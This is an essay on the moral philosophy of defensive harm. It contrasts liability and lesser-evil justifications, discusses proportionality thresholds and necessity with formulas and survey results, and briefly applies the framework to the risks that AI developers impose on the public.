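# Necessity When Harm Falls on the Uninvolved: Lesser-Evil Justifications, Liable Attackers and AI Risk

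## Two ways to justify harming someone

The ethics of defensive harm is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with when one person may injure or kill another to prevent harm. It covers self-defence, the defence of others, rescue, policing and war. Most writers on the subject assume that people have strong moral rights against injury and killing. Disregarding such a right without a good enough reason wrongs the person who holds it, even if the results are better overall. Writers who accept these rights therefore need to explain why it is ever permissible to harm someone who has not consented. The two main explanations in the literature are that the person harmed has no right against the harm in the circumstances, and that the right is intact but something much more important overrides it.

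Two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrate two ways to justify harming someone. In the first, Attacker is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy, and Victim can survive only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. In the second, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and Engineer, a bystander, can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks that Victim may throw the grenade, and most people think that Engineer may divert the trolley. The justifications must differ, though. Engineer can argue that diverting the trolley saves more lives than it takes, but can't point to anything the workman has done. That argument isn't available to Victim, because the grenade kills one person to save one.

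Victim has a liability justification. A person is liable to a harm when, through their own conduct, they have no right against it in the circumstances, and Attacker's attempt at murder puts him in that position. McMahan (2005) distinguishes liability from desert in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill them even when nobody needs to die, but liability provides no such reason. If Attacker gives up and goes home, Victim no longer has a defensive justification for harming him.

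Engineer has a lesser-evil justification. The workman is a bystander, someone who is not liable and has no part in creating the threat. He keeps his right not to be killed, and Engineer may override it only because a much greater harm will otherwise occur.

The trolley verdict is less secure than its fame suggests. Philippa Foot, who devised the case in 1967, gave the choice to the trolley's driver. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave it to a passer-by who finds a switch beside the track and would kill nobody by walking on. Thomson argued that the passer-by may turn the trolley too, and compared this case with that of a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy young man for his organs. Both choices would kill one person to save five, but everyone Thomson asked thought the surgeon must not operate. So a lesser-evil justification depends on more than the number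 of deaths.

One possible explanation of the difference is that the surgeon needs the young man's body, while the passer-by could save the five just as well if the workman were not there. Thomson doubted that this fully explained it. If the side track looped back towards the five, so that only the workman's body would stop the trolley, Thomson thought the passer-by would still be permitted to turn it. Much later Thomson accepted Foot's own solution, a change of mind that *Thomson's Trolley Problem* describes and disputes. Foot's principle is that killing one person is worse than letting five die, which implies that the passer-by must not turn the trolley.

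For those who accept both justifications, which one applies affects what the person harmed is owed afterwards. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, describes a man who, rushing to save an infant at the edge of a precipice, knocks an innocent person to the ground and bruises their ribs. The rescuer acts rightly but still owes the injured person an apology or some compensation, whereas a defender who kills a villain to stop a murder owes the villain's estate nothing. McMahan distinguishes infringing a right, which is acting against it with justification, from violating it, which is acting against it without justification. Engineer infringes the workman's right, but Victim neither infringes nor violates any right of Attacker's, because Attacker has no right against the defensive harm.

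The two justifications also count harms differently. Rodin observes that if fifty villains attacked one victim, all fifty would be liable to be killed, because we assess each attacker's liability separately. (Many philosophers find it hard to accept that there is no upper limit, especially where the attackers are not fully to blame.) The villain would also be no less liable if he were a surgeon on whom five other lives depended. But if the person with the bruised ribs were a surgeon who could no longer operate, the patients would count, because a lesser-evil justification depends on the effects on everyone.

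Attacker may not fight back against Victim's justified defence, but philosophers disagree about whether the workman may fight back. Suppose he could save himself with a grenade that would destroy the switch and kill Engineer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Quong thinks the workman may use it, at least where this does not stop the rescue of the five. McMahan thinks the workman may jam the switch harmlessly but may not kill Engineer, and Helen Frowe thinks he may do neither.

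### Proportionality and necessity

A person who is liable to harm is liable only up to a limit, which McMahan calls narrow proportionality. If Angela is about to slap Victoria over some spilled tomato juice, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower, Victoria has to take the slap. Wide proportionality is the limit on harm to people who are not liable, and it depends on how much good the harm achieves. A single act can be subject to both limits. When a defender throws a grenade at an attacker and the blast also injures a passerby, the narrow limit applies to the attacker's injuries and the wide limit to the passerby's.

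A defender may often do an attacker more harm than the attacker threatens to do. The limit on harming the walker is much stricter. As McMahan writes in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, the harm must be "substantially less than the harm the act would prevent". Some writers allow the two justifications to combine, so that liability justifies part of the harm to an attacker and any harm beyond that must be justified as a lesser evil.

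Harm can be proportionate and still be wrong because there was a better way. A harm is necessary if no available alternative would achieve enough of the good with sufficiently less harm. How much each harm counts depends on who suffers it. McMahan gives the example of a victim who can stop a would-be murderer either by breaking his arm or by a method that leaves him unhurt but breaks an innocent bystander's finger. The victim should break the arm, even though a broken finger is the smaller injury. But the attacker's liability doesn't always outweigh the difference in harm. If the choice is between killing the attacker and painfully bruising a bystander, McMahan thinks the victim should bruise the bystander.

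Necessity also complicates the claim that an attacker has no complaint. Suppose a gunman has chased Victim to a cliff edge. Victim could parachute to safety at little risk, but shoots the gunman instead. Both "internalists" and "externalists" about liability think the shooting is wrong. McMahan and other internalists believe that nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm, so Victim wrongs the gunman. Externalists believe that the gunman's own conduct settles his liability, and they usually think Victim acts wrongly without wronging him. The externalist position seems harder to maintain when the attacker is making an honest mistake and the defender could step aside.

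### What makes someone liable

Hardly anyone doubts that a jealous murderer is liable. The standard hard case is McMahan's conscientious driver, who keeps the car well maintained and always drives carefully. Freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can survive only by blowing up the car with the driver inside. Four accounts of liability differ on whether the driver is liable, or on the reasons for the same verdict.

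On the culpability account, a person is liable only if they are to blame for an unjust threat, meaning one of harm to which the victim is not liable. The driver is blameless and so is not liable. Many philosophers find this account too restrictive because they think the pedestrian may use the explosive.

Thomson's causal account does not require blame. A person who will otherwise kill Victim, and has no right to do so, will violate Victim's right and therefore lacks a right not to be killed. The driver is thus liable. So is someone whom the wind has blown down a well and who is about to crush the person at the bottom, even though the falling person has done nothing. Critics object that by the same reasoning a falling stone would violate rights. Thomson could reply that only moral agents have duties to breach, but a second objection is harder to answer. A person who maliciously blocks the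 way out of a fire is surely liable. If agency is irrelevant, someone who blocks it innocently must be liable too, and Thomson did not believe that.

McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend a responsibility account, which falls between these two. To be liable, a person must be morally responsible for an unjust threat, but need not be to blame for it. The falling person is not responsible, but the driver is, because the driver chose to drive knowing that it carried a tiny risk to others. Since someone must now suffer the harm, McMahan thinks it fairer that it fall on the person who took the risk. He contrasts the driver with a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. The man is about to press "send" and kill someone, but he is not liable, because making a call is not the kind of act that carries a risk to others.

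On this account, liability comes in degrees: the more culpable someone is, the more liable they are, and the looser the limit on what a defender may do to them. McMahan concedes that the moral difference between the driver and the pedestrian is slight. He infers that if the pedestrian could save herself by injuring the driver non-fatally and accepting a minor injury herself, she might have to do that, and killing him instead might wrong him.

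McMahan makes a lot depend on a slight difference. Seth Lazar has objected that the pedestrian could also foresee a small chance of meeting an out-of-control car. If both took a chance, he argues, it is unclear why the driver should bear all the harm when the two could toss a coin. The difference between the driver and the man with the phone is also smaller than McMahan suggests, since any given phone could be wired to a bomb, though this is extremely unlikely. And McMahan admits that if an ambulance driver's good reason for being on the road removes liability, he can find no principled place to draw the line. People also drive to take a child to the doctor or a sick dog to the vet.

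Quong's moral-status account bases liability instead on treating other people as though they lacked rights that they have. In the Public Ethics Radio interview *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), he argues that a society which weighs everyone's interests equally might well permit careful driving while foreseeing that it will kill some people. Someone who drives within that practice gives others the respect due to them and forfeits no rights if bad luck leads to harm. Someone who speeds to get to a film opening fails to give others that respect and may be liable. David Clark has pointed out a problem with this account. A person who wrongly believes they have a lesser-evil justification does not deny that the victim has rights, and would therefore escape liability for the mistake.

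None of the four accounts fits everyone's intuitions, and the driver's status remains open. But all four hold that a person becomes liable by threatening to wrong someone, and this shared point matters more for the harder cases of uninvolved people. Some writers extend liability further, to would-be killers whose guns turn out to be empty, the sleeping lookout of a gang of robbers, or a person who refuses an easy rescue. Even on these wider views, a person must have attempted something, joined in something or failed in a duty to be liable, not merely been in the way of a harm.

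### A permission to favour oneself

Quong thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver to avoid being run over, even though he is not liable, because morality lets each person give their own life somewhat more weight than it has from an impartial standpoint. Philosophers call this an agent-relative permission, and several treat it as a third justification for harm. It differs from liability because the driver and the pedestrian are both innocent and both have the permission, so the driver may defend himself in turn.

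An obvious objection is that such a permission would let people save themselves at anyone's expense. Quong replies by distinguishing between eliminating a threat and exploiting a person. A defender who vaporises the falling person with a ray gun eliminates a threat, since the defender would have been safe had that person never been there, whereas a defender who grabs someone nearby as a shield against a bullet is saved by using that person. Quong thinks exploiting someone in this way is much worse and that the permission does not cover it.

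Critics doubt that limits of this sort will hold in every case, for instance where someone must trample an innocent person to escape. McMahan (2018) rejects the result itself, because a threatener who is not responsible for the threat has forfeited no more than a bystander has, and killing either of them is not normally the lesser evil. Lazar keeps the partiality but uses it differently, arguing that the duties people owe to those close to them change what counts as the lesser evil when they defend them. In any version, the permission belongs to people with a personal stake and offers little to a disinterested third party.

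### What "stricter" can mean

Philosophers commonly treat a lesser-evil justification as stricter than a liability justification. "Stricter" covers three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The most familiar difference is that harming a bystander requires more good to be at stake than harming a liable attacker. Victim may kill Attacker to save a single life, but Engineer may not kill the workman to save only one. No one may override a bystander's right unless the good exceeds the harm by some amount, called the threshold.

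A separate claim is that harm to a bystander counts for more when an agent compares the available options. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) uses the term "morally weighted harm" for what the agent should compare. The idea is to multiply each harm by a factor that is lower if the person who suffers it is liable and higher if they are a bystander. The case of the arm and the finger shows that this weighting differs from the threshold. Saving a life is easily important enough to justify breaking a bystander's finger, but breaking the finger is still wrong if breaking the attacker's arm would also save the life.

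The remaining claim concerns which alternatives should be compared. Suppose two runaway trolleys are each heading for a different group of five, and Engineer has time to divert only one. Diverting the first will kill a workman, while the second can be diverted onto an empty track. It seems clear that Engineer must divert the second, although this does not save the first five. If so, the chance to save other people can make a killing unnecessary. Oberman defends a view of this kind in *Killing and Rescuing* and accepts that its implications are radical, because widespread poverty and disease create many opportunities for peaceful rescue.

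*Necessity and Other-Defence* extends the set of alternatives in a different way. It includes what other agents are able and willing to do, but only to avert the same threat. If the pedestrian knows that a rescuer will stop the careful driver's car with spike strips, the pedestrian may not blow the car up. Both arguments apply to liable attackers as well as to bystanders, so anyone who thinks that bystanders in particular benefit from a wider search for alternatives needs a further argument.

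AI development imposes risks on the public and on future generations, who have threatened no one and are not liable under any of the four accounts. Developers could try Quong's argument about driving, that a practice which gives equal weight to everyone's interests infringes nobody's rights, but they would first have to show that AI development is such a practice. Otherwise, they would most naturally appeal to a lesser-evil justification. The standard for that justification would have to specify how much good must be at stake, how heavily the possible harm counts against it, and which safer alternatives developers must consider.

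## How much good must be at stake before a bystander may be harmed

In the trolley case, Engineer first has to compare diverting the trolley, which saves four lives on balance, with leaving it alone. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, would have Engineer kill the workman for a much smaller benefit, such as saving two people, or even saving one person and sparing another a broken leg.

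Most people who believe in rights think a gain of that size is too small. If any net gain could override the workman's right, his interests would count no more than if he had no right. Another reason is that, as Rodin points out, someone who damages another person's property still imposes costs and risks that the owner had a right not to bear, even if he fully intends to pay for the damage. Rodin thinks it may be permissible to burn an acre of someone's land to keep a wildfire from engulfing five, and the owner's right then becomes a claim to payment. But nobody can compensate the dead, and Rodin does not think anyone may intentionally kill one innocent person to save five. The ratio is one to five in both cases, so something else must explain the stricter standard for killing.

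### What goes into the comparison

As with the fifty villains, a defender who faces several attackers does not add up the harms to them. The harm to each attacker, hᵢ, must not exceed Lᵢ, the most that attacker is liable to suffer. When the harm falls on bystanders, the agent must add up the harms to all of them, H = h₁ + h₂ + …, and compare the total with G, the harm that the act prevents. Rodin's explanation is that liability depends on the conduct of the two people in conflict, whereas a lesser-evil justification compares whole outcomes.

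Harms to the victims of an attack add up under both justifications. Killing a man to stop him breaking one person's arm would be disproportionate, but killing him may be proportionate if he is about to break a great many arms. Rodin is less sure that trivial harms add up in this way. Someone responsible for an irritating noise is surely not liable to a severe injury, however many people hear it.

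McMahan and Rodin disagree about why it seems wrong to kill 500 soldiers to free ten innocent people they are holding prisoner. McMahan thinks each soldier is responsible for too small a share of the wrongful imprisonment to be liable to be killed. Rodin thinks each soldier is liable, but that killing all of them would be the greater evil. On Rodin's view, a liable person's death counts for less than a bystander's, but it still counts for something. If it counted for a fiftieth as much, killing the 500 would be as bad as killing ten bystanders, which is a great harm to do for ten people's freedom. An advantage of Rodin's explanation is that a soldier's liability doesn't depend on how many comrades he has. It also implies that judging attackers one by one does not always settle whether a defender may kill them all.

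### A fixed threshold or a ratio

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Absolutists think that no consequences can make such acts permissible. Threshold deontologists think that consequences may override a right once enough is at stake. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, took this position in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about Israeli interrogators and terrorist suspects. On his view, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but torture may become permissible if it would save enough people.

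There are at least two ways to write the condition down. Measure G and H in the same unit, such as lives. A fixed threshold requires

G − H ≥ T,

where T is the same amount for every right. A ratio requires

G ≥ k × H,

where k is greater than 1, so that the surplus the agent needs grows with the harm.

If T is 4 or k is 5, Engineer may divert the trolley to save five people but not to save four. The formulas give different results once the harm changes. With T at 4, it would be permissible to kill 100 people to save 104, but wrong to break the workman's finger to save three lives, because the gain would be less than four. Neither result is believable. With k at 5, someone who kills 100 people must save 500, while someone who breaks a finger need only prevent a harm five times as bad as a broken finger.

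A single ratio for all rights is probably still too simple, as Rodin's wildfire suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes a fixed threshold from a "sliding scale" on which the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, so it takes much more to justify stepping on a baby than on a snail. In *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, Cook (2017) similarly expects a much higher threshold for murder than for lying. In the second formula, k would then be larger for more serious rights, so a graver harm would raise the required good through both H and k.

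Philosophers have suggested widely different values of k for killing. Defenders of the usual trolley verdict need a value of five or less. Thomas Nagel mentioned fifty deaths as an example of an evil large enough to justify deliberately killing one innocent person. The encyclopedia's example of a threshold for torture lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand. Both formulas also assume that the agent knows who will live and who will die. Neither limits what large numbers can justify, which matters if very large future populations count.

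### Using a person and harming them as a side effect

This variation comes partly from how the victim is harmed. An agent harms someone as a means if the plan depends on that person's presence or injury. The harm is a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan would work just as well without it. Diverting the trolley kills the workman as a side effect. In Push, another familiar case, an agent can save the five only by pushing the workman into the trolley's path so that his body stops it, which harms him as a means.

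Many philosophers who would divert the trolley would not push the workman. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, explain this by saying that people have a more stringent right against being killed as a means than as a side effect. They suggest, only as an illustration, that saving three people might justify diverting the trolley, while pushing might require saving a hundred. Anyone who agrees with Thomson about the looped track, where the workman's body also stops the trolley, will doubt that the gap is this large.

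Rodin accepts the distinction but thinks people rely on it too heavily, especially in war. A police officer may not save one innocent person by firing a shot that will also kill a bystander, even if the officer does not intend that death, yet military planners have tolerated civilian deaths on much weaker grounds. Civilians killed as a side effect can no more be compensated than people killed on purpose. Rodin would therefore bring the standard for side-effect killing much closer to the standard for intentional killing, which is very strict. Rodin finds it extremely hard to think of a case outside fiction in which it was justified to intentionally kill someone who was not liable and would not have died anyway.

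The distinction also affects which goods an agent may count. Rodin imagines a surgeon who has promised to be home by six and can make it only by driving through town at 200 miles per hour. The surgeon reasons that if he kills a pedestrian, he can make up for it by using the organs to save a dying patient. He still may not drive that fast, because even though he doesn't intend to hit anyone, he is relying on the pedestrian's death to produce the benefit that is supposed to excuse it. Rodin's rule is that an unintended harm can be offset only by the good effects of what the agent is trying to achieve, not by good effects of the harm itself. If the surgeon were racing home to collect a colleague for a lifesaving operation, the patient's life would count. Rodin applies the rule to Israel's 2008 campaign in Gaza. Some Israeli officials suggested that the unintended harm to residents had helped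 to discourage support for future attacks, and Rodin argues that this benefit could not help to justify the harm.

### Alexander's objections

Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, made the best-known attack on Moore's position, arguing mainly that thresholds are arbitrary. Why should it take a thousand lives to justify torturing an innocent person, rather than nine hundred or two thousand? Alexander suspects that deontologists add a threshold only because respecting rights would sometimes be disastrous, and that nothing else in their theory supports it.

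Any exact threshold also produces odd results near it. Suppose the threshold is a thousand, and 999 people will die unless someone kills an innocent person. The killing is impermissible. But if someone drags one more person into danger, the killing becomes permissible, and all thousand can be saved, including the person who was dragged in. Conversely, if a thousand people are in danger and one escapes, the killing becomes impermissible, and the other 999 must be left to die.

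Threshold deontologists also have not settled how to reason once the stakes reach the threshold. Suppose that killing one person will save a thousand, and that killing a second will save two more. If ordinary consequentialist reasoning applies at that point, the second killing is permissible too, even though saving two people could not justify it on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other possibilities, such as continuing to give extra weight to harms that the agent causes.

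Moore compares a threshold to the top of a dam, an image he credits to Joseph Raz. Water can rise behind a dam for a long time before any spills over, and the deaths of 999 people likewise have a great deal of moral weight even if they are not quite enough to justify a killing. Moore developed the reply in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a book that Heidi Hurd edited. On his account, the agent should follow whichever duty is more stringent on both sides of the threshold, which is the duty not to kill below it and the duty to save lives above it.

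This seems a good answer to the charge that thresholds have no place in a theory of rights, but it does less to explain where any particular threshold lies. If we could judge how stringent a duty is only by asking how many lives would override it, stringency could not explain that number. Cook insists that we must judge a duty's stringency from the duty itself before asking what would override it, but declines to say where any threshold lies. Still, the same difficulty arises outside the theory of rights. Nobody knows how many days of toothache are as bad as a broken leg, but few people conclude that the two cannot be compared.

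The case of the extra person is more awkward. One could reply that someone who creates an emergency to have an excuse for killing loses that excuse. Rodin takes this view of a person who deliberately provokes an attack so that he can kill the attacker. But the reply covers only the person who did the dragging. A stranger who arrives a minute later and finds a thousand people in danger may still kill to save them. A supporter of thresholds can soften this result by treating the threshold as vague, so that one extra person never settles whether killing is permitted, but must then accept that some cases have no definite answer.

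Another criticism is that threshold deontology is consequentialism in disguise, since a sliding scale may permit exactly the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to harms the agent causes. Saul Smilansky similarly argues that a theory in which rights only sometimes outweigh consequences is a mixture and doesn't deserve the name of deontology. Cook answers that rights nearly always outweigh consequences, because a true deontologist sets thresholds very high, at something like Nagel's fifty to one. Cook doubts that a theory which weighted the two at 80:20, or four to one, would qualify. By this standard, many people who would divert the trolley to save five are hardly deontologists. The label matters less than the reasons behind the verdict. Someone who believes that the workman had a right can explain why his family is owed something afterwards, which is harder for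 someone who treats his death only as a harm to be weighed against others.

### What people say when asked

Psychologists have tried to find out how many lives people think must be saved to justify harming a bystander. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) recruited 100 Americans online for each of several small studies and divided them between two versions of a question. In one study, 72 per cent thought it acceptable to switch the trolley from five people to one in the standard case, but only 28 per cent thought it acceptable to switch it from one person to another. When the choice was between two paintings, 60 per cent accepted the switch, so a dislike of interfering for no gain does not fully explain the reluctance to trade one life for another.

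*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes experiments in which participants read about Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack only if bystanders are killed. Participants rated their confidence that Harry should go ahead on a scale from −5 to 5. Most were confident that he should not kill 99 people to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. The first two plans both save one life on balance, so participants were not judging only by the net number of lives saved. In another study, ratings were almost identical for killing one to save two, ten to save twenty and 100 to save 200. If ordinary judgments follow a threshold, it looks more like a ratio of lives saved to lives lost than a fixed number of lives.

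The ratio also seems to affect how easily people decide. On one popular theory, accepting a killing for a better outcome takes mental effort because people must overcome an intuitive objection to it. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, tested this in three experiments, giving some participants a demanding mental task in the first and putting some under time pressure in the other two. At very favourable ratios, such as one person killed to save 500, participants accepted the killing more often, and neither the extra task nor the time pressure made a difference. This fits Moore's view that a much stronger reason can overcome a strong one, though the ease of a decision doesn't show that it is correct.

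Other results are much less favourable to thresholds. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes a study in which 918 people considered a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected and killed ten healthy ones to develop a vaccine. The species varied between groups of participants. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), the average rating was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs. Asked how many humans would have to be saved to make killing ten right, 65 per cent said no number would be enough. This is hard to reconcile with Kahane's earlier claim in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that most people would push a man off a footbridge to save a thousand others, or even dozens.

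Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The vaccine researchers use their victims as a means, while the trolley kills as a side effect. Offering "never" as an answer may also encourage people to state a principle they would abandon in a bad enough case. Nelkin and colleagues found that people were more willing to act in a concrete story than in an abstract one at the same ratio. If wording can change the answers this much, the experiments cannot give a precise value of k.

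These answers rule out some simple descriptions of ordinary opinion. If everyone were either a strict consequentialist or an absolutist, the same people would approve of killing one to save two and killing one to save 100. The large difference between the answers means that at least some people care about the ratio. For side-effect killings, most Americans in these samples would apparently put the threshold above one life and no higher than five. There is no comparable agreement about killing as a means. These results don't establish where the threshold ought to be, since most people could be wrong, but a philosopher who proposes a very different number should probably be able to explain why.

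### Whether a lesser-evil act is required

Suppose enough lives are at stake to justify Engineer in diverting the trolley. Most deontologists think he may then choose whether to divert it. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that he ordinarily must, because diverting the trolley is a kind of rescue. People have a duty to rescue others unless the rescue would require too great a sacrifice from them or violate someone's rights. Pulling a switch requires very little sacrifice from Engineer, and if he has a lesser-evil justification, diverting the trolley infringes the workman's right but does not violate it. He therefore has to save the five.

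There are several ways to resist this argument. Thomson, after her change of mind, would say that diverting the trolley does violate the workman's rights. Alec Walen and David Wasserman think that becoming a killer is in itself too much to demand of anyone. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept Frowe's position on both points but reject the principle about rescue. Frowe admits that the reasons for and against acting could be exactly balanced, and that either choice would then be permissible. She can treat this as a rare exception, because any small additional good, such as saving a sixth person's leg, would tip the balance and make the rescue required.

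Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that the reasons may be only roughly balanced. Someone undecided between two otherwise identical law firms should take the one that pays slightly more. But someone torn between law and philosophy will probably still be torn if the law firm raises its offer a little, because the two careers are good in such different ways. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think the choice between saving lives and respecting the workman's right is more like the second choice. If five lives roughly balance the right, six may too, and Engineer may still refuse.

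They offer a simple model of how far this freedom extends. If N is the smallest number of lives that makes infringing a right permissible, acting is required only above M × N, where M is greater than 1. Suppose M is 5. If N is 3 for diverting the trolley, Engineer may choose whether to divert it when between 3 and 15 lives are at stake, and must divert it when there are more. If N is 100 for pushing the workman, the optional range runs from 100 to 500. These numbers are again only illustrations, and nothing in the argument shows that M should be the same for every right. The model also replaces one threshold with two, so Alexander could ask for an explanation of both.

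Ordinary opinion is closer to Gordon-Solmon and Pummer than to Frowe. In Sheskin and Baumard's first study, 70 per cent of one group said it was acceptable to divert the trolley towards one person to save five, but only 36 per cent of another group said it was required. When the side track was empty, 92 per cent said diverting the trolley was required. Most participants therefore recognised a duty to rescue but did not think it extended to killing someone. Frowe could reply that people who accept the duty when the side track is empty have not thought through what it implies.

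The dispute also affects how low we should be willing to set the threshold. On Frowe's view, if saving five lives is enough to permit killing someone, then refusing to kill to save five is ordinarily wrong. Someone who finds that hard to accept can either raise the threshold or agree with Gordon-Solmon and Pummer that, over some range of stakes, an agent may kill but doesn't have to.

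## Comparing the options when a bystander would be harmed

An agent who can save enough people to reach the threshold may still have a better option. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, distinguishes proportionality from necessity by what each compares. We judge whether a defensive act is proportionate by comparing it with doing nothing, which means submitting to the attack or, for a third party, staying out of it. We judge whether the act is necessary by comparing it with other ways of preventing the same harm, such as a different method of defence, negotiation or retreat. A defender whose plan is proportionate but unnecessary can therefore use a better plan, while one whose plan is necessary but disproportionate has to accept the harm.

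A proportionate act can still be wrong if a less harmful one would achieve the same end. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan imagines a soldier in an unjust war who is about to kill 1,000 soldiers on the just side. They can stop him with either of two weapons. One causes an injury from which he will soon recover, and the other leaves him in chronic pain for life. Lifelong pain for one attacker is not excessive when 1,000 lives are at stake, but using the second weapon would plainly be wrong.

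### Which harms to count

On the simplest definition, a defensive harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker. If Victim can stop Attacker either by killing him or by breaking his leg, she must break his leg. Philosophers still describe the necessity constraint this briefly. For example, *Compensation and Necessity in War* (Bazargan-Forward 2026) says its purpose is to ensure that we inflict the minimum harm in averting unjustified threats.

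In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar starts from the simple definition and revises it in stages. He first objects that it ignores everyone except the attacker. Suppose Victim can shoot Attacker in the arm or the leg, and both wounds would be equally bad for him, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. Victim should obviously aim at the arm. The reason can't just be that the danger to the bystander makes the leg shot disproportionate. If Victim were also protecting nine other people, some danger to one bystander might well be proportionate, but aiming at the leg would still be wrong.

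A comparison that includes everyone cannot count all injuries equally, as the case of the arm and the finger showed, so Lazar replaces harm with morally weighted harm. On this second version, a harm is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by inflicting less morally weighted harm, whoever suffers it. Victims may also count their own injuries at full weight. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a victim may push a culpable attacker off a ledge, breaking his leg, instead of jumping and breaking their own arm, even if the broken leg is the worse injury.

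A single multiplier for each person is probably too simple. If liability justifies only part of the harm to an attacker, his lower multiplier should presumably apply only to that part. McMahan is unsure whether the rest of the harm counts as much as the same harm to a bystander who is not liable to anything. He notes that many people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to over-punish a guilty one by the same amount, and defensive harm may be similar.

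### Judging by the evidence

Lazar next asks whose knowledge the comparison should use. He imagines a defender who shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. Another defender throws a grenade at an attacker standing beside a bystander, although a rifle shot would have put only the attacker at risk. By a fluke, the attacker's body blocks the blast and nobody dies. If we judge by all the facts, the first defender's act was unnecessary and the second's was not, though most people would say the reverse.

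Judging necessity by all the facts also creates a more general problem. Anyone who can shoot an attacker dead could nearly always have disabled him with a perfectly placed shot instead. Lethal self-defence would then almost never be necessary, and we would reach something close to pacifism without discussing whether killing is wrong. Lazar therefore asks what a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would judge, and compares the risks of harm rather than the harms that result.

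### When one option is more likely to work

The definition so far treats every option that might avert the threat as equally good at averting it. Lazar considers this an important mistake that philosophers and lawyers commonly make. Suppose Victim has a 0.9 chance of surviving if she shoots Attacker dead, and a 0.5 chance if she disarms him, which would break one of his ribs. Disarming him might work and does less harm, so the definition requires it. The definition would still require disarming him if that gave Victim only a 0.1 chance of surviving, so it would give her survival almost no weight.

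Lazar considers letting Victim first choose the most effective proportionate option, then requiring her to give it up only for a less harmful option with at least as good a chance of success. This has the opposite fault. If killing Attacker had a 0.9 chance of success, and disarming him by breaking his rib had a 0.85 chance, Victim could kill him. The rule also gives bystanders too little protection. Suppose Attacker is threatening two people and will grab a bystander as a shield if Victim shoots. With two lives at stake, shooting may be proportionate despite the danger to the bystander. Victim could then shoot even if that were only slightly more likely to succeed than disarming Attacker. Requiring only a "similar" chance of success would help a little, but the same problem would arise for options that just miss counting as similar.

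No cut-off seems to work, because the importance of a better chance depends on how much it would harm other people. Lazar's final definition therefore compares a defensive harm with each less harmful alternative. The harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would judge that, in every such comparison, the extra reduction in risk to the people under threat justifies the extra risk of morally weighted harm.

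We can write each option as a pair [h, b], where h is the morally weighted harm it risks inflicting and b is the morally weighted harm it can be expected to avert. A more harmful option, [h₂, b₂], passes against a less harmful one, [h₁, b₁], only if

h₂ − h₁ ≤ b₂ − b₁.

In Lazar's first example, a choice between [10, 10] and [11, 10], the second option inflicts one more unit of harm and averts no more. In his other example, a choice between [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second option inflicts five more units and averts only four more. Lazar thinks the second option fails both times because one unit of harm achieves nothing. His definition therefore stays close to the ordinary meaning of "unnecessary" even when the options are not equally effective.

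The options [11, 10] and [15, 14] are not an ideal example, because both inflict more weighted harm than they avert and so are disproportionate anyway. A choice between [10, 20] and [15, 24] is a better example. Both options avert more harm than they inflict, but the second inflicts five more units of harm than the first to avert four more.

The figure for b should include harmful side effects on the people under threat. If disarming Attacker were certain to work but would break Victim's arm, she would have to ask whether avoiding a broken arm justifies killing him instead of breaking his rib.

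More than one option can pass the necessity test. Suppose Victim can shoot Attacker, behead him with a sword, disarm him by breaking his arm, or do nothing. Shooting is the most likely to work. Beheading him fails the test because disarming him is at least as likely to work and does much less harm. If the better chance of survival from shooting justifies killing Attacker, both shooting and disarming pass, and Victim may choose either.

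### McMahan's counterexamples

McMahan independently reached a similar view by attacking what he calls the traditional understanding of necessity, on which a defensive act is unnecessary only if an alternative with at least an equal chance of success would cause less harm. His first counterexample is the case of the attacker's arm and the bystander's finger. Breaking either is certain to work, so the traditional rule favours breaking the finger.

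In the second case, two culpable attackers are trying to kill an innocent victim. If she kills both, she has a 99 per cent chance of survival, though they will still cause her a minor injury. Her only other option will certainly protect her completely without hurting the attackers, but it will kill a bystander as a side effect. This option works better and causes fewer deaths, so the traditional rule cannot exclude it and seems to exclude killing the attackers. Yet she clearly may not kill a bystander to improve her chances by one percentage point and avoid a minor injury.

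A defender of the traditional rule could reply that proportionality already forbids killing the bystander, since one life does not substantially outweigh another. McMahan's third counterexample avoids this reply by making both options proportionate. Ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party can either kill all ten, with a 99 per cent chance of saving everyone, or kill just one, which is certain to save everyone but also kills two bystanders. Two deaths are plausibly proportionate to 100 lives, and the second option has the better chance of success and the lower death toll. McMahan still thinks the third party must kill the ten.

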